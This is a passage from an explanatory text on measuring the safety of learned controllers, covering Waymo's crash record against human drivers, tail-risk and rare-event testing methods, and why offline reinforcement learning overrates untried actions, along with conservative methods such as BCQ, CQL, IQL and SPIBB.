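Peer-reviewed studies cover the earlier part of this record. The largest, by Waymo's own researchers, appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covered 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than among human drivers. The company uses the same methods for its later figures, but reviewers have not checked each update.

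The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a not yet peer-reviewed preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. To avoid relying on Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% qualified, even with doubtful cases included. Over about 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate of crashes that hurt someone was 81% lower.

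That is very close to Waymo's 82%, although the underlying rates differ a lot. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 7.25 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27 for human drivers over a wider area around the city and without the added crashes. They also left out Waymo's most minor crashes, which lowered its rate too. If there were no reduction, two methods this different would be unlikely to both produce a large one by chance.

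The agreement is weaker in the details. Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds in San Francisco and 3% more in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on two crashes. They also had to rely on the mileage that Waymo chooses to publish. About half the Waymo cars in the crashes they counted were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

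### What critics say about deaths and mapped roads

Critics point out that severe crashes are too rare to support firm conclusions and that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, as Quartz reports.

For serious injuries, the first objection is weaker than it sounds. By March 2026 the benchmark implied about 50 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo had been in about three. The exact 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction lies between 82% and 99% if the benchmark is right. A small count is informative when the expected count is large, but for Atlanta Waymo put the expected count at only about 1.2. Its table shows a 100% reduction there because no such crashes occurred, though an average human driver would also have had none about 30% of the time.

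For deaths, 270 million miles is too short a distance to show whether Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes that involved Waymo cars, none apparently Waymo's fault. One person died in San Francisco in a collision of at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo, a motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo in Arizona in 2025, and a pedestrian died in a crash in Dallas in August 2026. The first two crashes fall within the 270 million miles. At the human rate from 2013, we would expect about three deaths over that distance. A count of two is compatible with anything from a twelfth of the human rate to almost two and a half times it. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate includes freeways and counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved.

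Waymo's total is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's record includes deaths. Counting only the deaths Waymo caused would make the comparison with human drivers invalid, because the human rate includes every death regardless of blame. Waymo publishes no separate result for fatal crashes because it has driven too few miles. Its cars covered about 50 million miles from April to June 2026, and at that pace 11 billion miles would take about 55 years.

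Much of the public argument depends on which outcome people have in mind. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* relies on serious injuries, which it says occur at about a tenth of the human rate. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, written when Waymo gave 50,000 rides a week, looked at deaths and estimated that the company would need perhaps 20 years without a death to match the average driver. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argues that the question is still open. The evidence supports The Argument on injuries and Koopman on deaths.

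The objection about mapped roads concerns how far the result extends. Comparing the cars with human drivers on the same city streets fairly tests whether the cars are safer there, but it provides very little evidence about their safety on a farm track or in an unmapped town.

### How much of the record belongs to reinforcement learning

These miles are evidence about a complete taxi service, which includes maps, many sensors and remote staff who help the cars with rare or confusing situations. They do not measure how safely a policy trained by reinforcement learning drives by itself.

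Waymo's record shows that a system with learned parts can be much safer than human drivers in a limited area. The company has not published enough detail for outsiders to tell how much its software on the road relies on reinforcement learning, or how much the method contributes to that safety. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Waymo researchers (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving data, combining imitation of human drivers with reinforcement learning. In simulation, it failed at least 38% less often on the hardest test scenarios than a policy trained by imitation alone.

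### What an average return hides

Research papers on reinforcement learning usually report average return, which can rise even as serious failures become more frequent. Suppose two policies each run the factory arm for 100 ten-minute episodes. Policy A scores 90 every time. Policy B scores 95 in 98 episodes, but in the other two it rams the bin, damages the gripper and scores −100. Policy B still has the higher average, at 91.1.

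| | Average return | Mean of the worst 5 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90 | 90 |
| Policy B | 91.1 | 17 |

B has the higher average return, but A has a far higher conditional value at risk, which here is the average return over the worst 5% of episodes. B's worst five episodes are the two collisions and three ordinary episodes, so its conditional value at risk is (−100 − 100 + 95 + 95 + 95)/5 = 17.

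A tail measure can still miss a disaster that is rare enough. If B rammed the bin only once in 1,000 episodes, a test of 100 episodes would contain no collision 90% of the time. Even with unlimited testing, collisions would make up only 2% of the worst 5% of episodes, and B's tail mean would be 91.1, still better than A's. Testers therefore need to count serious harms separately and apply the rule of three to that count.

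*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to measure more than average performance. It measured the spread of results, using the range of the middle half, and the risk of bad ones, using the average of the worst tail. It applied these measures over time during training, across training runs that differed only in their random seed, and across repeated rollouts of one finished policy. The first two matter to researchers who need training to work repeatedly, while a factory that buys a finished policy depends mostly on the third. The experiments used Atari games and simulated control tasks, so they illustrate the measures but don't show how reliable any physical machine is.

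### Searching for failures and simulating rare events

Testers can search for failures deliberately instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance, which wastes most trials on situations the policy handles easily. An optimiser varies the lighting, the positions of the parts and the timing of a technician's reach, and keeps the changes that bring the simulated arm closest to a collision. The program that beat KataGo worked similarly, steering games towards positions that ordinary opponents almost never create.

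A search for failures can reveal a serious weakness in hours and give engineers specific failures to fix. It cannot measure the failure rate, because it doesn't sample situations in proportion to how often they occur. A search that finds no failures proves little unless the search space includes the dangerous situations and the optimiser is good enough to find them.

*Importance sampling* does produce a rate. The tester simulates dangerous situations far more often than they occur and then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

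estimated failure rate = (1/N) · Σ wᵢ · fᵢ

Here N is the number of simulated trials, and fᵢ is 1 if trial i fails and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the natural probability of the situation in trial i divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose one bin in 10,000 contains shiny parts tangled together, and the simulator produces such a bin in half of its trials. Each tangled bin then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 500 of 1,000 trials will have tangled bins. If the arm fails on 100 of them and on no other bins, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or one failure in 50,000 attempts. Ordinary testing would need about five million attempts to produce 100 failures.

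This reduction in testing depends on three assumptions. The tester must know how often tangled bins really occur. If they make up one in 1,000 bins rather than the assumed one in 10,000, the arm's real failure rate is ten times the estimate. The simulator must also reproduce how shiny parts slip and reflect light. And the arm must have no other weakness in situations the test rarely includes, because a few hundred ordinary bins cannot rule out a failure in one of every 10,000.

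It is hard to know which situations to oversample when the agent almost never fails. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) addressed this by using failures from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. They trained a network on those failures to predict which starting conditions were dangerous, then tested the final agent mainly on those conditions. In simulated driving and humanoid control, this found failures and estimated their rates many times faster than random testing. The speedup depends on the final agent having weaknesses similar to those of the earlier versions. The predictor could miss a kind of failure that appears only late in training.

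*Splitting* is another way to simulate rare events. It divides an accident into stages, such as the arm entering a technician's space, failing to slow down and then making contact. The simulator runs until some trials reach the first stage, then makes many copies of those trials and continues from there. If 1% of trials pass each of the three stages, the chance of contact is 0.01³, or one in a million, and a few thousand trials per stage are enough to estimate it. The method assumes that accidents pass through the stages the tester chose, but a sudden motor fault that throws the arm sideways would skip them.

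All these methods reduce the number of trials needed, but their conclusions depend on the simulator's accuracy. A learned world model can also serve as the simulator, but a search for failures may then find mistakes in the model instead of weaknesses in the policy.

### Tested conditions and software versions

A measured failure rate applies to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose the arm completes 3,000 trials without a failure, 30 of them with wet parts. The full set supports a success rate of 99.9%, but for wet parts alone, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/30, or about 10%. If the factory later starts washing its parts before assembly, the 10% bound applies.

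Repeated trials also provide less evidence when they are similar. A thousand attempts on the same ten parts provide good evidence about those parts, but not about the thousands the arm will handle in a year.

Waymo's cars have the same problem on a larger scale. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* lists recalls after Waymo's taxis drove into flooded streets, closed roads and construction zones. The cars' average record can still be excellent because most miles involve neither floods nor roadworks. The cities in the company's safety analysis also have no significant snowfall, but in July 2026 it was preparing to operate without drivers in Denver, which gets plenty of snow.

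Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free trials returns to zero whenever developers change the policy, because a retrained neural network can lose abilities it had before. Restarting the count after every update would make a claim like 99.9999% reliability almost impossible to test. Waymo pools miles from many software versions because each version alone has too few crashes for a useful comparison, and it assesses each new release separately before deployment. The older miles are relevant only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old ones, which the company has to show by other means, such as replaying earlier near misses in simulation.

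## Why learning from logged data overrates untried actions

Ordinary Q-learning on a fixed log tends to assign the highest values to actions nobody has tried, and the finished policy then takes those actions on the real machine.

### How a guess becomes a target

Suppose the factory arm's old controller always lowered the gripper slowly from directly above the bin. One transition in its log starts with the gripper high over the parts and ends with it just above them. Q-learning moves the value of that slow descent towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). The reward r and the next state s′ come from the log, but the maximum is taken over every command the motors could carry out at s′, including a fast sideways sweep that the controller never made.

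The network has to estimate a value for the sweep, and no recorded outcome constrains that estimate. Because the update takes the maximum over actions, an estimate that is too low does little damage, while one that is too high becomes the target. The estimated value of the slow descent then rises because it leads to a state where the sweep is overrated. Later updates spread the overestimate to the transitions before the descent, even though the log contains all of them and their rewards are accurate.

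A live trial of the sweep would scatter the parts and correct the estimate, but the log contains no such trial. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) notes that overestimates can even help in live training, because they lead the agent to collect data where it has little.

*Extrapolation error* is the error in a value estimate that comes from a mismatch between the log and the states and actions the current policy would produce. The most obvious cause is that an action is missing from the log. An action can also appear too few times to show all its outcomes. For example, a grip that slips once in five tries may hold in all three recorded attempts. Training also samples the log evenly, so the network fits common transitions better than rare ones, even if the new policy would encounter the rare ones often.

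Actor-critic methods have the same weakness, because the actor learns to choose actions the critic overrates. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) describes this problem for chemical plants and paper machines, where logs record how a few expert operators handled start-ups and product changes. In live training, engineers steady Q-learning with double Q-learning, which uses one network to choose the next action and another to value it, and with target networks, which are older copies of the network used to compute the targets. According to Durkin and colleagues, these methods reduce the overestimation only slightly when the data are fixed.

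Often nobody can test an untried action to check its estimated value. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, trains policies on intensive-care records to choose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. If the network overrates a combination that doctors avoided, nobody can give it to a patient just to correct the estimate.

### Ten actions that are all worth nothing

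Even when a network's estimates are right on average, the highest of them tends to be too high. Suppose every reward is 0, so every action is truly worth 0, and each state has ten available actions. If the network's estimates are right on average but have a standard error of 1, the average of the ten estimates is about 0, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54.

The update uses the highest estimate as its target. If b is the average bias before an update, the bias afterwards is

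b ← γ · (b + 1.54)

Starting from zero with γ = 0.99, the bias is 1.5 after one update, 15 after ten and 97 after a hundred. It levels off at 0.99 × 1.54/0.01, or about 152. The limit depends on how many actions the maximum compares:

| Actions compared | Average of the highest estimate | Limit of the bias at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 56 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 152 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 248 |

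This calculation assumes that the errors are normally distributed and independent across actions, that errors of the same size arise at every update, and that data never reduce them. Real networks violate these assumptions. Their errors on similar actions are usually similar, and if all ten actions shared one error, choosing the highest estimate would add no bias. Their errors are also much smaller for actions common in the log than for untried ones.

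The end of an episode also limits the bias, because the last step has no next state to take a value from. The robot arm's trips last about 60 steps, so the bias at the start of a trip would be just under 70 standard errors. But even if the standard error were 0.01, this bias would add almost 0.7 to the estimate, on a task where the highest possible return is 1.

Real estimates can also grow without limit, because the same network computes the values of recorded and unrecorded actions. If its estimate for an untried sweep is always 5% above its estimate for the recorded descent, each round of updates multiplies both by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04. After 200 rounds, both estimates are more than 2,000 times as large.

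Extrapolation can lead to a bad policy even without random errors or a neural network. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, A and B. Action A earns 1 in the first state, and nothing else earns anything. The best policy is to take A in the first state and B in the second, which leads back to the first. A log of this policy contains one example of each action. An older method, kernel-based reinforcement learning, estimates an action's value from recorded uses of the same action in similar states. With only one example of A, it gives A the same value in both states, about 50.3 at γ = 0.99, against 49.8 for B. It therefore chooses A in both states, even though its values for A in the first state and B in the second are correct.

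### The same data, with and without live trials

An agent trained on logged data could do badly just because the data is poor. To rule this out, Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents at the same time in Hopper, a simulation of a one-legged robot hopping forward. Both used DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, and both learned from the same growing set of transitions. The only difference was that one agent chose the actions that went into the set. Over a million steps, the other agent did much worse in every run.

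The researchers also compared each agent's value estimates with the returns its policy earned. The live agent's estimates stayed stable, but the other agent's drifted far from the true returns, even though both used the same algorithm and data.

Better data did not fix the problem in two further experiments. The first used a log from an agent that added a lot of random noise to its actions for a million steps, so it covered a wide variety of states and actions. The value estimates were still highly unstable, and performance suffered. The second used a million transitions from a trained expert. The learner soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

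The researchers then let an agent depart from the expert's recorded actions, but only up to a set limit. As they raised the limit, the agent's performance fell and its value estimates became less stable. This links the failure quite directly to untried actions. The comparison of the two Hopper agents isolates the effect of untried actions less well, because the agent without trials would also have reached states that its partner did not.

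Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, tested whether the cause was ordinary overfitting, which more data would reduce. They trained another standard algorithm on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Its actual returns were negative but its value estimates were large and positive, and enlarging the log did not close the gap. More data from an expert mostly repeats the same actions, so it adds almost no information about the actions the expert avoids.

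Kumar and colleagues also compared logs of a million transitions each from a random policy, a half-trained one and a near-optimal one. A standard actor-critic algorithm often did well on the random log and failed on the near-optimal one. The range of actions in a log can therefore matter more than the quality of the recorded behaviour. Near-optimal data, they write, "does not illustrate mistakes", whereas random behaviour covers all actions, so the log contains evidence against the bad ones.

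They describe how errors spread with an inequality. The error in an action's value after an update is at most the new error from fitting the target, plus γ times the largest expected error among the actions in the next state. Training reduces the fitting error only for recorded actions. In a small grid world, where the true values are known, they saw large errors move from rarely visited squares into well-recorded ones.

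All these robots are simulated, and their continuous motor commands make unseen actions especially common. However, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found similar failures in Atari games, where an agent picks from a short list of joystick moves. Trained on logs from a single policy, the existing algorithms scored below both a live agent and the policy that made the logs. The strongest algorithms also had stable value estimates. The evidence for extrapolation error in unmodified algorithms is therefore strong, and newer offline methods such as BCQ, CQL and IQL were designed largely to limit it.

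### Copying avoids the maximum but not the drift

Behaviour cloning copies the old controller without estimating the value of actions, so it avoids inflated estimates. But a clone still drifts away from its logged data, and *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) illustrates why with a simple example. Suppose the clone chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each of H steps and gets no reward from its first mistake onward. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and the clone then forfeits the reward from the remaining H − t + 1 steps. When mistakes are rare, the expected loss is about εH²/2. The formal bound is the smaller of H and εH², up to a constant factor.

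With one mistake per thousand steps, the difference between a clone that recovers at once and one that never does looks like this:

| Length of task | Steps lost with immediate recovery | Steps lost with no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 60 steps | 0.06 | 1.8 |
| 120 steps | 0.12 | 7.0 |
| 600 steps | 0.6 | 149 |

When a task is ten times as long, the clone that cannot recover accumulates about 83 times as much error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) showed that DAgger's expert labels can bring this growth close to linear. This works only where recovery is possible. An expert can easily steer a gripper back when it is a centimetre off course, but no later command can retrieve a part that has fallen behind the conveyor.

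Recent theory weakens the quadratic dependence on episode length under particular conditions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is lower when the clone gives higher probability to each recorded action. It considers the chance that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in an episode, instead of counting mistakes per step. If that chance is 1%, the clone's average return is below the expert's by at most 1% of the task's largest possible return.

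For this chance not to grow with task length, the expert must always choose the same action in the same state, the clone's network must be able to represent the expert's policy, and the same network must control every step. The loss then grows only linearly with task length when each step earns its own reward. If the total reward is capped, as with the arm's single point for a placement, the loss need not grow at all. Foster and colleagues found this pattern in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, where the clone fell no further behind its expert on longer tasks.

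The square remains when each step has its own separate rule. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm can do better without extra assumptions, even if it can act in the environment during training. The square can also remain when the expert's choices are partly random and rewards add up over the task. This case matters for factory logs because two operators often clear the same jam differently.

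When a clone outputs motor commands, its error may grow faster than quadratically with the length of the task. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the growth can be exponential, even when the machine is stable both by itself and under the expert's control. The instability comes from the feedback between the machine and an imperfect copy of its controller. If each step enlarged a deviation by 10%, an initial error of a tenth of a millimetre would reach three centimetres after 60 steps.

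*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains why the softer bounds do not rule out exponential growth. They require the clone's distribution of actions to be very close to the expert's in a strict statistical sense. This is feasible when the actions are a few joystick moves, but a predicted motor command almost always differs at least slightly from the recorded one. Exponential growth is still a worst case, and Foster and colleagues saw no sign of it when they cloned a simulated walker that also takes continuous commands.

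One way to reduce the drift is to have the policy output a short sequence of commands and carry out several before using a new camera image. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that this leaves fewer decision points at which errors can feed back into the policy. But the arm also reacts later if a part slips halfway through the sequence. Another remedy is a log with better coverage. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* finds that this can prevent the error growth even when the machine is unstable.

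### Measuring coverage

Coverage has a formal definition that compares how often the new policy would do something with how often the log shows it. In its simplest form, the *concentrability coefficient* is

C = max d(s, a)/μ(s, a)

where the maximum runs over all states and actions. Here d(s, a) is the share of its time that the new policy spends in state s taking action a, and μ(s, a) is the share of the log made up of that same pair. If the new policy behaves exactly like the old one, C is 1. If it does anything the log never shows, C is infinite.

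If the arm ran continuously for two years at ten commands a second, its log would hold about 630 million transitions. Suppose one in a million of these shows the gripper approaching from the side, and a new policy would do this in 5% of its steps. C is then at least 50,000, and the log has only about 630 examples of the side approach. A log ten times as long from the same controller would have about 6,300 examples, but C would stay the same.

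Kumar and colleagues use a broader version of C that covers the states any permitted sequence of policies could reach. Their worst-case bound on the value error multiplies this coefficient by the fitting error and by a factor that grows with the square of the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 that factor is around 10,000, so poor coverage quickly makes the bound useless. The bound also includes a penalty for excluding good policies, because a learner allowed only to repeat the old controller would have excellent coverage but could not improve on it.

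Coverage varies from state to state. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) define the *behavioural support* of a state as the actions whose share of the recorded choices in that state exceeds a small threshold, so a state missing from the log has no supported actions. They still regard drift into such states as a practical bottleneck for offline learning.

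### When good features and broad data are not enough

In ordinary supervised learning, better inputs to the network can make up for limited data. A *feature* is a number calculated from the state and action, such as the distance between the gripper and the nearest part. In the most convenient case, an action's true value is a weighted sum of known features, and supervised learning would need only a modest number of varied examples to find the weights.

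Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What Are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that offline reinforcement learning can fail even when the true value of every policy is a weighted sum of the given features and the log covers all the features well. In the problems they constructed, any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the task to get even a rough estimate of one policy's value.

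Errors can multiply as the learner works backwards through the task. If each step doubles the error, 20 steps make it about a million times larger. Statistical errors shrink only with the square root of the number of samples, so offsetting this growth would take about a trillion times as much data. Errors can multiply even when the log covers every feature, because the new policy can combine features in ways that do not appear in the log.

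Good coverage of states and actions does not always solve the problem either. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) constructed problems in which C is bounded and the learner has candidate value functions that include the right one, but the number of samples required still grows with the number of possible states. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a workstation give about a million states, and each further fact doubles that number.

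These results describe worst cases, and a factory arm may be much easier. Its physics is fairly smooth, and a new policy that stays close to the old one avoids most of the difficulty. But the results still mean that neither a large log nor a well-chosen set of features guarantees a good policy. A developer also needs to keep the new policy near the recorded behaviour or make stronger assumptions about how values at one step relate to values at the next. Those assumptions are hard to check from the log alone.

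### Few accidents and few recoveries

Safety makes the coverage problem worse, because the people who produce the logs try to avoid the events that a safe policy needs to learn about. Suppose the old controller touched a person once in a million trips. At 600 trips an hour, two years of continuous running gives about 10.5 million trips, with about ten contacts among 630 million transitions. If each contact fills one transition and training uses random batches of 256 transitions, about one batch in 250,000 includes a contact. The network can fit the rest of the log very well while learning almost nothing from those ten contacts.

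A log from careful operators can also lack evidence of the danger they were avoiding. Suppose operators always slow the arm when a technician reaches towards the bin. The log then contains many slow, harmless movements near a technician, as well as fast movements with nobody nearby, which place more parts per hour. It contains no fast movements near a technician, so the network may combine the two patterns and rate such movements highly.

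The problem remains when harm is measured by a separate safety cost, because a network has to estimate that cost for untried actions too. If ten actions have the same true cost and their estimates have a standard error of 1, the lowest estimate is 1.54 too low on average. A policy trained to choose low-cost actions will tend to choose the ones whose danger the network underestimates, so it may appear to meet the limit on harm while exceeding it.

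Logs also contain few recoveries, for similar reasons. An operator who rarely lets a part slip leaves few examples of how to catch one, and after a collision somebody presses the emergency stop and the recording ends. The log may contain many cleared jams, but these do not show how to brake when a hand is already in the way. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* lists as an open question how an expert could provide good actions from bad states.

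Some logs do include riskier actions. Durkin and colleagues note that plant operators sometimes push past the intended settings to finish switching products sooner, at the risk of breaking safety limits. The resulting logs show what happens near those limits, but only for the risks the operators chose to take.

In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the standard algorithm often learned well from a log of random actions, but that log came from a simulated robot that could act randomly for a million steps without hurting anyone. No factory would collect such a log with a technician beside the arm. Engineers could stage some of the missing situations at low speed, with a dummy in the technician's place, but they would have to work out in advance which situations the new policy will get into.

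## How offline methods stay close to the data, and what that leaves unsafe

Most offline methods deal with actions whose values are overestimated by keeping the new policy close to the logged behaviour. They restrict which actions the policy may take, lower the estimated values of unfamiliar actions, or train using only the values of recorded actions. This makes learning from a fixed log workable, but it does not check whether the recorded behaviour was safe.

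### Choosing actions like those in the log

BCQ, short for batch-constrained deep Q-learning, comes from Fujimoto and colleagues, who also named extrapolation error. It first trains a generative network on the log to produce actions that the old controller might plausibly have taken in a given state. The policy draws n candidates a₁, …, aₙ from this network, lets another network ξ adjust each by at most Φ, and takes the one with the highest value estimate:

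π(s) = the adjusted action aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ) with the highest Q(s, aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ))

The factory arm imitates its old controller if BCQ uses one candidate and Φ = 0, and BCQ becomes ordinary Q-learning if it uses a huge number of candidates and Φ is as wide as the motors allow. BCQ trains two value networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate when it computes targets. The two networks tend to disagree where data are scarce, so this weighting steers the policy away from actions that lead there.

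In simulated robot tasks, BCQ always matched or beat the policy that generated its training data. One dataset came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added heavy noise to its other actions. BCQ did far better than this noisy expert, while behaviour cloning did poorly.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GEM* that with more candidates, the highest estimate is more likely to belong to an overrated action with little data behind it. GEM therefore subtracts a penalty when several value networks give different estimates for a candidate, and adds a bonus for actions that are common in the log.

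A simpler method, TD3+BC, adds one term to TD3, an existing actor-critic algorithm. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the policy to maximise the average over the log of

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

The first part favours actions with high value estimates. The second subtracts the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded action a. If each motor command lies between −1 and 1, the squared distance is at most 4 per command, but the size of Q depends on the units of reward. Fujimoto and Gu therefore set λ to 2.5 divided by the average size of Q in the data. On some tasks, performance fell when they changed the 2.5 to 1, which favours imitation, or to 4, which favours the value estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that TD3 already reduces overestimation by using the lower of two value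 estimates.

Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on 15 logs from D4RL, a standard benchmark of simulated tasks on which an expert scores about 100. TD3+BC averaged 65, while behaviour cloning averaged 40.

The squared distance can cause trouble when a log contains two good ways to do something. Suppose half the operators steered the gripper to the left of a post and half to the right. The command closest to both on average would steer the gripper straight into the post. The value estimate should discourage this, but if nobody ever hit the post, the critic has no data on collisions. Wang and colleagues avoid such in-between actions by giving the policy several peaks, so it can represent both routes and select one.

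### Lowering the values of unfamiliar actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change the value estimates instead of restricting the policy. Their method, CQL, trains the value network to minimise

α · (average Q of actions the policy prefers − average Q of recorded actions) + ½ · (average squared Bellman error)

The last term fits the data as in ordinary Q-learning, by reducing the Bellman error, which is the gap between an estimate and its usual target. The first average lowers the values of the actions currently estimated to be best, and the second raises the values of recorded actions. The two effects nearly cancel for actions that the policy often chooses and that are common in the log. The setting α controls how strong this correction is.

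When the values are stored in a table, one update gives

Q(s, a) = target − α · (π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1)

where π(a|s) is how often the new policy takes the action in that state and β(a|s) is its share of the recorded choices there. Suppose the log has a slow descent 95% of the time and a fast one 5% of the time, while the new policy would use each half the time. With α = 0.05, the value of the fast descent drops by 0.45 and that of the slow one rises by 0.02. The average value under the new policy falls by about 0.21.

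Some individual estimates can therefore still be too high. Kumar and colleagues prove that the estimate of the policy's average value is a lower bound on the true value if α is large enough to outweigh sampling error, and more data reduces the α required. Their main proof covers values stored in a table, and they extend it to linear functions and to a simplified theory of neural networks.

A large α also pulls the policy back towards the logged behaviour, including its mistakes. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data in different proportions for two simulated robots, and reports that CQL's performance fell as the share of random data grew.

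### Training only on recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, never asks the value network about an unrecorded action during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) replaces the maximum over next actions with a separate estimate V(s), which approximates the value of the better recorded actions in a state. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) writes the method as three losses, which do the following:

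- Q(s, a) moves towards r + γV(s′).
- V(s) moves towards the Q-values of recorded actions. Squared errors count with weight τ when Q is above V and 1 − τ when it is below.
- The policy clones the recorded actions, each with weight exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s))), where β is a number the designers choose.

Suppose the log contains three equally common actions in one state, with values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. At τ = 0.5, V is their average, 0.5. It rises to 0.59 at τ = 0.7, 0.72 at τ = 0.9 and 0.79 at τ = 0.99. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ = 0.7 as a balance between using the best recorded actions and avoiding noise in a limited sample. The policy copies all three actions equally when β = 0, but copies the best six times as strongly as the worst when β = 3.

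Estimating Q and V separately also limits how much credit an action gets for a lucky outcome. Q averages over what happened after each action, and V then gives more weight to the actions with higher averages. A risky grasp that works once in five attempts should get credit for its average result, provided the log contains enough attempts to include the failures.

IQL avoids unseen actions during training, but the finished policy must still choose an action in every state the arm reaches. In an unfamiliar state, the network extrapolates from the actions it copied.

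The three approaches have fairly similar average scores. Wang and colleagues list 48.1 for TD3+BC, 47.0 for CQL and 48.3 for IQL on a log from a partly trained HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner. On a similar log from the one-legged Hopper, the scores are 60.3, 59.1 and 67.5. ReBRAC, a later extension of TD3+BC, scores 64.0 and 102.3 on the same logs, so design details can matter more than which of the three ideas a method uses.

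### What pessimism guarantees

Pessimism in general means subtracting a penalty where data are scarce. Its main theoretical justification comes from *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2021), which shows that the loss depends on how well the log covers a good policy, so the log does not have to cover every policy.

The argument is short. Let V(π) be the true value of a policy and L(π) a penalised estimate that is never above it. The learner chooses the policy with the highest L. Then, for any good policy:

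V(good) − V(chosen) ≤ V(good) − L(chosen) ≤ V(good) − L(good)

The first step holds because L(chosen) is at most V(chosen), and the second because no policy has a higher L than the chosen one. The size of the penalty on the good policy therefore limits the loss. If the log covers that policy well, both the penalty and the loss are small.

For the factory arm, suppose a careful policy is truly worth 0.90 and its penalised estimate is 0.85. A wild sweep has an unpenalised estimate of 1.20 but almost no data, so a penalty of 1.15 brings it down to 0.05. The learner therefore rejects the sweep, and whatever it chooses is worth at least 0.85. Without penalties, a learner would have chosen the sweep. To prevent that, the log would have to contain evidence against every bad policy that might otherwise get a high estimate.

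The guarantee is weak when the data doesn't cover any good policy well. It also requires L to be a true lower bound, which is hard to ensure. In a table, the penalty can shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records, so four times as much data halves it. A neural network shares what it learns across states, and counting identical records helps little when no two camera images are the same.

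### Keeping the old behaviour where data are thin

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) uses the old policy as its fallback. Microsoft Research's *Reliability in Reinforcement Learning* summarises the rule as "if you don't know what you're doing, don't do it." The learner may change the old policy where the log has enough examples to support the change, and it reproduces the old policy everywhere else.

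Suppose that in some state the old controller used a slow descent 80% of the time, a side approach 15% and a fast descent 5%. The log contains 800, 150 and 50 examples of these actions, and the designers require at least 100 of each. The fast descent has too few, so in the basic version the new policy keeps it at 5% and gives the other 95% to whichever of the remaining two has the higher value. A softer variant allows larger changes as the uncertainty shrinks.

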